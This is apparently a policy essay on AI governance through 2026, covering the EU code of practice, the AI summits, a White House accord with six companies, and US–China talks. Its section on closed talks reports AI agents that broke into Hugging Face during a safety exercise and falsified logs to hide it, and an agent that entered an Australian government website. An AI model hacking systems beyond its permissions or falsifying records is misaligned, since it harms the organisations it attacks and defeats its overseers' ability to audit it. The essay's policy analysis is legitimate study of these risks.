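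People who took no part in the drafting can also use the published wording. In February 2026 the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry after a member of the European Parliament complained that the code contained exemptions from the Act's rules on reporting energy use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026).

This openness strained the staff time of small organisations, and many civil society groups had only one or two people to follow the whole process. They had 14 days to comment on the first draft and 19 on the third, and the second came out six days before Christmas. The third draft was nearly a month late and arrived without notice, so nobody could set aside a week for it in advance. Participants sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it.

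Finding allies also took time. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards to see who might agree with her.

Specialised non-profits could keep up with the drafting. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* describes contributions to all four working groups and written feedback on several drafts. Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the process. Others stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them, although one representative worried that their presence allowed the drafters to "rubber stamp" the result.

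The AI Office used much the same method for another code, on transparency in generative AI, which it began drafting in October 2025. It planned only two working groups over about ten months (European Commission, 2025), which should be more manageable for an organisation that can spare only one person.

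## Closed talks and public hearings

The European code took about a year to write, and anyone could read the drafts. Governments also deal with frontier risk in smaller and quicker settings, and by autumn 2026 they had new reasons to act quickly. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. Another OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website.

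In the two weeks from 23 September, the UN Security Council heard from the heads of AI companies, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, and President Donald Trump signed a safety accord with six companies. The New York City Council held a hearing on 5 October, and an Australian parliamentary inquiry heard from OpenAI the next day.

### The Senate's private forums

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, convened nine AI Insight Forums, where senators listened to invited guests without the press or the public. The first forum brought together the heads of large technology companies, union leaders and rights groups, so Stephanie Hare's comparison with Bletchley, in Hüsch's collection, was fair with respect to inclusion.

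It is less clear whether Schumer's forums or the Bletchley summit was more open. Schumer's office named the individual guests, which the British government never did for Bletchley, and published written statements from many of them. But there was no public transcript, so outsiders can't read how the guests responded to one another.

The senators could have held public hearings instead, since their committees can summon witnesses. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had answered senators' questions in public in May 2023, four months before he attended the first forum. A private session can help legislators who are still learning a subject, since the guests have less reason to perform for the cameras. The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024, which made non-binding suggestions to Senate committees. It is hard to tell whether the unions' presence changed the roadmap.

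### The network of safety institutes

After Bletchley, several governments set up AI safety institutes like Britain's and launched an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group was almost the same as at the leaders-only session at Bletchley, except that Germany and Italy belonged only through the EU and Kenya was new. Neither China nor any Latin American country was a member.

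The members test models together and publish some of their methods, but the network has no power over companies and can't stop its own members from changing direction. Chesterman points out that two years after Bletchley, Britain and the United States had both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. The new names show how much the network depends on each government's domestic priorities, though they don't prove that the institutes test less.

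Still, the network has a better reason than most closed forums to keep its membership small, because its members may exchange details that could help an attacker. A government without an institute has to rely on what the members publish, which helps explain the complaint in Geneva about Western dominance.

### One page at the White House

The accord of 29 September fits on one page, and Trump posted it on his social network, Truth Social, so anyone can read what the companies promised. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with him. Under its terms, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, each company will have four layers of control:

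- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

No law enforces these promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The accord also has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies could therefore all keep their promises even if some hired more lenient auditors than others.

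The auditors report to the company's own board. None of the four layers obliges anyone to publish the findings or show them to the government. The accord provides for less disclosure than the commitments sixteen companies made at Seoul, which included publishing their safety frameworks.

The six don't include Amazon or Microsoft, which signed the European code, or any European or Chinese developer. No union, rights group or member of Congress signed. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The terms don't give anyone else a place at those meetings. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so some details of a future law could come from meetings that only the companies attended.

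The signatories and Trump's advisers already disagree about what comes next. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. If Amodei gets his way, Congress will have to debate the rules in public. Otherwise, each of the six companies will be supervised by its own board.

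Because the text is public, a journalist or legislator can at least ask Meta who its auditor is and which directors sit on the committee. A moral promise may also weaken as people leave. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia but had resigned as its chief executive by 20 November, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The accord commits the companies as well as the people who signed, but Huang's successor did not personally make the promise.

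### Two presidents and no agreed text

The White House announced its dialogue with China in a fact sheet late on 25 September, after Trump had met President Xi Jinping in Washington. Officials from both countries would discuss the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and would meet again by November. The two governments would also set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other.

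Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would first require each government to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the system. Triolo thought an agent that broke into websites in the other country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the Australian one would probably meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's.

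Before the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The presidents met on 19 November. By the next day, China had published a summary of their conversation but the White House had not, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

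Outsiders therefore have to piece together what Xi and Trump agreed on AI from separate accounts. Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, reports Xi's words in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump described the agreement at a press briefing, and Bessent described it in a television interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

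| Speaker | Date | Account | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi | 19 November | The two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control | Global Times |
| Trump | 20 November | "We're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us" | KJZZ |
| Bessent | 20 November | Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes | AsiaOne |
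| Bessent, in the same interview | 20 November | "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | AsiaOne |

These accounts are compatible but differ considerably. Xi's reported remark doesn't mention the military, and Trump didn't explain what the guardrails would be. Bessent's first version covers any military decision and his second covers only major operations, so only the first would clearly require a human for a drone strike on a single vehicle.

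A published sentence would settle this. Nobody can hold a government to a promise without knowing what it was, and the summit declarations and the UN Dialogue can't easily make up for the missing text because they leave out military AI. Both armed forces may prefer some vagueness, and the two governments may not have agreed on any wording yet.

The reason for the agreement is also unclear. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, but two months later he announced joint guardrails. KJZZ mentions that growing technology outages in the United States had put him under pressure, which may have helped change his mind.

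No third country takes part in the US–China dialogue, and some business leaders have been closer to it than most governments. Huang attended the Trump–Xi summits in Beijing and Washington, though he may not have joined the talks on AI. An American company's agent entered one of Australia's websites, but a channel between Washington and Beijing would not oblige anyone to warn Australia if this happened again.

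The experts who spoke to VOA expected little from the dialogue, though some thought even a modest result would be worthwhile. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was a first conversation about how each country sees the risks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at another event that the September results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve given their relations. If they are right, demanding a public text and a wider group of participants could end the talks without improving them. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

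### The companies at the Security Council

Outsiders could learn far more about the Security Council meeting on 23 September because the speakers addressed it in public. France convened the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Altman, Amodei, Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue and Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, briefed the members. Three of these four lead AI companies, and none represents workers or a rights group.

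Amodei suggested that governments make narrow agreements every country would support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He also suggested that they help build evaluations that keep up with AI development and set common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Delangue wanted stronger standards for disclosing incidents and thought unequal access to powerful AI was a bigger danger than powerful AI itself. His company had used a Chinese model to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, because comparable American models had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

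Bengio criticised the companies, telling the Council not to accept their claim that competition traps them, because "the race is not a law of nature" but a result of their own choices (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). Anyone can quote his remarks and ask Altman or Amodei to respond, whereas the official summaries from Bletchley seldom show who criticised whom.

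Unlike the summits and the UN Dialogue, the Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every member of the UN. But only 15 countries sit on it, and any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that the Council should share good practice and not establish "a global regulatory scheme". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for more cooperation across borders. Given the American position, a binding resolution on frontier models had almost no chance of passing.

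The Council had already met on AI in 2023 and 2024, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. The 2026 meeting may have influenced opinion more than policy, but it left a record that critics can use. Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and called for democratic processes. Six days later, OpenAI signed an accord under which AI companies' boards oversee their own safety controls. The company could answer that an elected president had signed too, and that the accord allows for later laws. Outsiders can debate whether OpenAI's positions are consistent because both texts are public.

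### What a hearing can do

Speakers at the Security Council normally read out statements, and the members reply with statements. Nobody has to answer a follow-up question. At a legislative hearing, elected members question the witness directly and can return to a point the witness has avoided.

The Australian case shows where a parliamentary inquiry helps. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government website in June and accessed both public and non-public files. An inquiry can ask OpenAI when it discovered the intrusion, when it told the government, and what it has done to prevent another, whereas a summit host could invite the company to talk about safety in general. The Australian inquiry heard from OpenAI thirteen days after Albanese's disclosure.

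Many legislatures, including New York's city council, can order witnesses to attend or hand over documents, while a summit host can only invite people. Committees seldom need to use this power, because a company that refuses to come looks as though it has something to hide. Witnesses also risk a penalty if they lie to a committee, unlike participants in a summit roundtable.

Hearings can include people whom summits leave out. Parliamentary inquiries usually accept written submissions from anyone and publish most of them, so a nurses' union can get its evidence on the record without travelling or being invited. New York's council committees generally let members of the public testify, although a few minutes at the end of a long hearing may not persuade anyone. A warehouse worker fired on the basis of an algorithm's output could speak there in her own name, whereas the UN Dialogue would have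 required an organisation to nominate her.

The House of Commons hearing a week after Bletchley showed the value and limits of public questioning. Matt Clifford explained how the hosts had divided the second day, but he would not discuss the negotiations. The committee could have pressed harder, but legislators have limited time and often know much less than the witness.

Geography is a more serious obstacle, because an Australian committee cannot easily compel an executive who lives in San Francisco to appear, so the company can send a local manager who took no part in the decisions instead. Even after a good hearing, a committee can usually only recommend changes, and the government may ignore them. A city council can pass local laws and control what software its departments buy, but it has no authority over whether a laboratory trains or releases a model.

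Committees can also take evidence in private, for instance on exactly how OpenAI's agent entered the Australian website. The public would then learn little more than that a private session had taken place. But members of opposing parties would hear the evidence, and in Britain and Australia the legislators decide whether to publish it later. A closed summit session differs because the host both chooses the guests and decides what outsiders may know.

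### Speed and public scrutiny

The incidents of 2026 are a strong argument for some small groups. An AI agent that spread through hospital computers could do most of its damage in hours, and two officials who can phone each other would help more than a meeting of 163 delegations. Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On this view, a modest alert channel between the two leading AI powers could grow into a larger institution.

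But urgency justifies only some closed talks. Two governments should be able to alert each other without consulting anyone, but urgency doesn't justify letting the companies set auditing standards among themselves, since that work will take months and other people could join it. The two governments also have time to write down and publish a rule about human control of weapons, since it should last for years.

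Critics could see the accord and the dialogue as signs that decisions are moving to places where fewer people can follow them, but the evidence is mixed. Closed decisions are not new, since the testing agreement at Bletchley also came from a small session, and the Security Council meeting and the hearings gave outsiders a good deal to follow in the same two weeks. Critics could rightly point out, though, that fewer governments were involved than at Bletchley, where 28 attended the summit and those outside the small session could ask the others what had happened. In September 2026 the White House made one agreement with six companies and the other with China, and no wider group of governments was involved in either.

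The closed and public routes also depend on each other. Triolo's first condition for the alert channel was that each country make its AI companies report serious incidents. The White House accord doesn't meet this condition, because it sends the reports to company boards. In the United States, a lasting national duty to report would probably need an act of Congress. To write one, legislators would have to find out how the companies discovered what their agents had done, and how long the companies waited before telling anyone.

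## What the summits produced, what they missed, and whether they are performative

Critics often call the AI summits performative, meaning that governments and companies attend mainly to be seen doing something about AI. Hickok and colleagues warn that summit promises "risk becoming performative" because nobody formally tracks them from one meeting to the next.

To judge whether a summit was performative, it helps to ask whether it led to an action that probably would not have happened otherwise, whether anyone checked that action, and whether the people who took part changed it.

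Suppose a minister uses a summit to announce £50 million for testing AI models. If the money was already in the budget, the summit added only publicity. If the summit led to the spending, someone still has to confirm that the ministry paid. And if the minister settled the amount before the guests arrived, attending gave them no say in it.

### A declaration, a testing plan and a scientific report

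The governments at Bletchley committed themselves to very little. In the declaration the UK Government published, they resolved to cooperate on frontier risk, build "risk-based policies" at home and support a network of scientific research. The only date they gave was for their next meeting. They also wrote "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, so a government could do nothing and claim that no action had been appropriate.

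The plan to test new models before release is also weaker in the official version, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), than in many descriptions of it. The document says governments "will plan to" collaborate, share test results where this is safe, and work towards common methods. It does not commit any company to hand over a particular model, or any model by a particular date.

The agreement's vague wording makes it hard to say whether anyone broke it. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The published statement contains no deadline, so the delay alone does not show that the companies broke a promise. The statement also lists ten companies, counting Google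 and Google DeepMind separately, and does not single out four. Any firmer terms must have been in private agreements.

The AI Safety Institute was a more solid result. Britain launched it in the same statement and told it to have tests ready for the models due in 2024. Velasco and colleagues also credit the summits with the American institute. Britain already had an AI taskforce, so it would probably have built some capacity to test models anyway. But the summit gave the government a reason to set up a lasting body by a fixed date, and several other governments then set up similar bodies. Participants also hoped to help developing countries build testing capacity, and Kenya's membership of the later network of institutes is a small step toward that.

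The International AI Safety Report is the Bletchley result that is hardest to dismiss as performative. All 28 participating governments could nominate experts, which gave them some influence over who worked on it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, records that a draft of the report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, was ready for the Seoul summit. Something similar might have appeared without Bletchley, since the UN later set up its own scientific panel, but that panel's first report came out more than two years after the Seoul draft.

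The *International AI Safety Report* has also begun to check other promises. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) pointed out that many of the safety measures companies had announced were voluntary. It cited a study which found that companies had kept earlier promises unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and worst on protecting their models from theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of whether companies had kept their promises to the White House. The report can publicise broken promises but cannot make companies keep them.

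### What the companies promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the most specific result of the summit series. The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists 16 signatories and eight commitments (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

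One threshold in a framework might be that no model may give a novice workable instructions for a biological weapon. The company then has to explain how it will test for this ability, which safeguards it will add, and what it will do if they are not enough. The signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case.

The companies set the thresholds themselves, with "input from trusted actors" such as their home governments. Civil society and the public appear only in the last commitment. In it, each company promised to explain how, "if at all", it involves outsiders in assessing its models, framework and compliance, so a company that involves nobody could keep the promise by saying so.

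Four more companies joined after the summit. The landing page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was updated on 7 February 2025 to add organisations, and it now lists 20. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, lists their frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table combines an early version of METR's list, from around the time of the deadline, with a later one, and marks the four newer companies with an asterisk.

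| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Others with a framework on METR's early list | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic*, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (draft) |
| Added on METR's later list | Nvidia* |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
| No framework on either list | 01.AI*, Inflection AI, MiniMax*, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

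Ten of the 16 original signatories had published a framework or a draft by the time of METR's early list. Nine days after the Paris summit opened, the Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. The two findings are compatible because METR lists what companies have published and does not endorse the contents.

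By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had still not kept their promise to publish, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included IBM, Samsung and all three Chinese signatories.

### Whether Seoul changed what companies did

Three companies had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so those did not result from it. But the International AI Safety Report's November 2025 update counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework, over half of them in 2025, the year of the Paris deadline. The deadline may have prompted these, but so may the EU's AI Act, which was already in force by then.

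A comparison with another voluntary scheme also suggests that Seoul had some effect. Under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, developers answer a detailed questionnaire, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that, of the six American and European companies it grades, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI sent substantive answers. They were also the three that had frameworks before Seoul. Meta and xAI sent nothing to the G7 scheme but published frameworks after signing at Seoul. The summit, or the approaching European rules, evidently influenced two companies that the questionnaire had not.

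The contents of the frameworks are less impressive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so technical difficulty does not explain all of the gaps.

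These criteria are demanding for such a young field. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring involved judgement, and they assessed written promises, not what companies do. Still, many of the low marks were for missing or vague details that an outsider would need to check a promise. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like a pause in development. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

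Ministers at the Seoul summit aimed to develop shared risk thresholds and planned to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, as the law firm Freshfields reported in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Shared thresholds would have let outsiders compare the companies' models on the same terms. At the end of 2025, however, the companies were still defining their own, often with subjective words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

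It is even harder to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for having outsiders check this, and reports that Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission such reviews. Under the other companies' frameworks, the public mostly has to rely on the companies' own accounts.

Some companies have also weakened their promises. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some had made pausing conditional on what competitors did. In its new policy of February 2026, Anthropic turned several of its binding promises into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Of the seven Seoul signatories in the index, Mistral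 and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had not published a framework.

These changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which makes no exception for competitors' behaviour in its promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model. The signatories reserved the right to change their approaches if they publicly explained why. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their wording without a clear justification, which breaks that condition too.

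The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify. But two of the reviewers, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng, had helped write Velasco and colleagues' memo, which called the first two summits successful, so not everyone on the panel was hostile to the series. Readers can also check for themselves whether Mistral has published a framework.

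Of the participants, the companies had the most influence on the commitments. *From Turing to Tomorrow* traces the idea to the frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already had. The British government published the commitments on 21 May 2024, the summit's first day, so the few civil society guests at Seoul had little chance to change them there.

Legislators have since made some of the promises enforceable. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The EU's code of practice also requires signatories to have a framework, and Velasco and colleagues argue that its drafters built on the summit commitments. These requirements may be Seoul's most important effect, but legislators could have copied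 the three earlier company frameworks without any summit.

### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris statement is harder to connect with any particular action. It gave priority to safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The American and British refusals to sign suggest the text had some substance, since a government has little reason to reject a statement it expects to have no effect. But the two governments may have objected mainly to what a signature would symbolise.

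The Paris summit was most useful as the deadline for the Seoul frameworks. Some people in the industry had wanted more from it. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute cites, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for greater focus and urgency.

In New Delhi, governments endorsed principles that CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes as voluntary. The declaration's seven parts cover subjects such as access to AI resources, secure and trusted systems, science and economic growth. Some of the wording is cautious. According to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026), governments "took note" of a voluntary network of scientific institutions and acknowledged the development of a voluntary platform for sharing ways to use AI for social empowerment. In diplomatic language,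 taking note of something means acknowledging it without endorsing it.

These projects may still prove useful. Hickok and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that many were at an early stage and that several depended on governments, companies and civil society working together. But the declaration has no mechanism for tracking whether anyone carries them out, so a platform could close without any government having to explain why.

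The text also appears to have been well advanced before the summit. On 10 February, six days before the summit opened, officials in Brussels sent EU delegations a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), marked for limited distribution. Its opening sentence is the same as that of the final version, in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). One matching sentence is weak evidence, but a researcher could compare the rest of the two texts to see what changed in the last nine days. Governments could comment before the summit, but most visitors probably arrived without having seen a draft.

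Commercial announcements competed with the declaration for attention. The headline of Nolan (2026), *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, also mentions a "$200 billion boost". Hickok and colleagues write that the summits often resemble trade shows. Trade shows can produce real investment, but investment alone doesn't make frontier models safer or protect people whom an algorithm has treated unfairly.

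### What the critics say is missing

Rights and labour groups think the summits have neglected harms that AI already causes, while safety researchers think governments have done too little about the dangers the first summit was meant to address. The table compares the main complaints with the two early documents.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration | Companies' Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Not mentioned, though privacy and data protection are | Not mentioned |
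| Discrimination | Fairness and "bias mitigation" appear in a list of issues to address | Not mentioned, apart from research on "societal risks" |
| Work | Employment appears in a list of areas where AI is in use | Not mentioned |
| Corporate concentration | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Remedies for people harmed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Binding limits | None | None; companies set their own thresholds |
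| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" named as a risk | Not named, but could count as a severe risk |
| Independent verification | General support for evaluation and testing | Outside evaluations "as appropriate" |

In the declaration, the governments affirmed "the necessity and urgency" of addressing human rights, fairness and privacy, which are among the rights groups' concerns. But its closing agenda covers only frontier risk, so it includes no planned action on these concerns. The AI Now Institute makes a similar criticism of the summits' formal agreements, arguing that they cover labour, competition and children's safety much less than future risks from the most advanced models.

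The New Delhi declaration treats work mostly as a question of skills. Business Today's summary mentions AI education, workforce development and training for public officials. A union would also want to know whether an employer may use software to fire people and how those workers can appeal, which training does not address.

Amnesty International made the harshest criticism of the New Delhi summit. In *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments*, Erika Guevara Rosas, a senior director at Amnesty, contrasted the summit's language with India's use of AI. Amnesty had investigated facial recognition in Hyderabad in 2021. In 2024 it documented an automated system in the state of Telangana that excluded thousands of people from help with food, income and housing. Guevara Rosas said the summit had "papered over" such problems while world leaders praised India's technological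 progress.

Guevara Rosas concluded that the summits had "time and again proven largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protections for rights. She is right about binding protections, because none of the summits has produced any. She also said that strong engagement with civil society was "woefully absent from the start", though civil society groups did run sessions in the main programme. Amnesty wants governments to prohibit technologies incompatible with human rights and to let the public take part in ways that affect the result.

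Safety researchers see the lack of protection against losing control of a model as the weakest point. Governments named the risk at Bletchley, but Stelling and colleagues found the companies' measures against it "vastly underdeveloped", since most frameworks only describe ongoing research. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the companies their lowest grades for existential safety, meaning protection against an AI catastrophe humanity might not survive. Some reviewers doubted that tools for detecting dangerous behaviour would be enough, because detecting it does not prevent it.

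The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul commitments also lack a method for verifying that companies have slowed or paused frontier development, and this gap has become more important. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support the option of slowing or pausing, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, every such call depends on several leading companies in different countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that others can verify. No company has offered to stop first. Governments would have to help arrange inspections, and a summit with American and Chinese officials would be an obvious place to start.

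Rights groups and safety researchers therefore agree on more than their dispute over the agenda suggests. Both want binding rules for companies and independent checks on compliance. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### The defence of the early summits

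Velasco and colleagues argue that the summits made some governments treat AI governance as a priority, and that regular meetings kept up the pressure. The Seoul commitments support the second point, because companies had to publish their frameworks by the next summit. The first point is harder to assess, because the memo doesn't name most of these governments and public interest in AI had grown enormously since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Many governments would have taken up the subject anyway, though perhaps later and with less attention to the most capable models.

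The memo also credits the summits with strengthening the position of safety teams inside AI companies. This is plausible, because an employee who wants more testing can point to a promise the chief executive made to two governments. The two authors from Google DeepMind may have seen this happen, but the memo gives no examples, and outsiders would have trouble finding any.

Getting China and the United States to sign the same declaration at Bletchley was a diplomatic achievement. The UK Government called the declaration a "world-first agreement" and stressed that both countries were part of it. They did not sign the same text again until the fourth summit, when both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, according to *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026). Both declarations were general and voluntary. Bletchley may have made later talks between the two countries easier, but they also had strong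 reasons of their own to talk.

Another defence is that the organisers of the 2023 summit had only a few months to prepare, so the choice was between a small summit and none. That is a good reason to have held it, but it doesn't explain the guest list, because a few seats for unions would not have delayed the summit or deterred China from attending.

Nobody can say what a more inclusive summit would have achieved, because there has never been a comparable one. New Delhi had far more visitors than Bletchley and a weaker text on frontier risk, but the host, theme and American president were also different. The UN Dialogue includes nearly every country, but participants had no declaration to negotiate. If the Bletchley organisers had invited twenty more rights groups and unions, the declaration might have mentioned remedies, or governments might have drafted the same text before the guests arrived.

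There is some evidence that a precise promise with a deadline led more companies to act than a general declaration did. Outside groups could also check the result, and neither required a large meeting. Wider participation might have improved the companies' promises, particularly on public involvement, but the Seoul record isn't enough to tell.

### Should critics attend?

A month before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute asked other critics of the industry, "Should we even engage?" Its essay gives several reasons to stay away: the organisers are not open about their plans, some consultations are a formality, and the agenda changes to suit powerful states and companies. The institute also argues that attending can help governments present voluntary promises as progress while companies carry on as before.

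Campaigners may achieve more outside the summits. AI Now thinks they have the most power in national politics and in local disputes over data centres. Laws on reporting accidents support this view. California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and New York's RAISE Act will require a report within 72 hours, as the Future of Life Institute explains. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul commitments has any such deadline. Companies don't always fill the gap themselves, as OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of incidents. For a charity with one person working on AI, a week at a state legislature could easily be more useful than a week at a summit.

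That choice is easier for a group in California than for one in Kenya. The Kenyan parliament has much less power over companies whose engineers and headquarters are abroad, and a summit may be one of a Kenyan campaigner's few chances to question their executives. AI Now notes that these executives have come to the summits while ignoring other international forums. Some have since addressed the UN Security Council, but few campaigners can attend its meetings either.

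AI Now also sees a chance to change how people talk about AI. At the first summit, the focus on extreme risks provoked a heated debate about present harms. The public-interest theme in Paris and the promises about democratising AI in New Delhi gave campaigners openings to argue that governments should deal with the dominance of a few companies. Guests can challenge the host's agenda, as Amba Kak did at Bletchley when she criticised the testing plan in front of the people who had just agreed it.

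But critics who come mainly for publicity have to compete with presidents and billionaires for news coverage, and they often lose. According to AI Now, people mostly remember the Paris summit for President Macron's boasts about French AI companies. Hickok and colleagues say the lasting image of the New Delhi summit is the Indian prime minister holding hands with technology executives, all of them men and most from large American companies.

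A group has the most reason to attend when it can win something specific, such as a sentence in a draft that governments are still negotiating or a meeting with an official who can propose that sentence. It has much less reason to attend when the organisers offer only a panel after the text is finished. Before booking a flight, the group can ask for the draft and the deadline for comments. If the host provides neither, the group can still send a written submission and spend the travel money on work at home.

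AI Now planned a series of conversations with the Aapti Institute and The Maybe to coincide with the New Delhi summit, with guests including Naomi Klein on climate, Meredith Whittaker on open-source AI and Timnit Gebru on smaller-scale AI. This middle course let the organisers use the public attention around the summit and still choose their own speakers and subjects. The groups that track the Seoul commitments are just as independent of the host. They can compare a company's promise with what it has published without being invited to a summit, provided the promise is specific enough to check.

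## What inclusive public deliberation would involve

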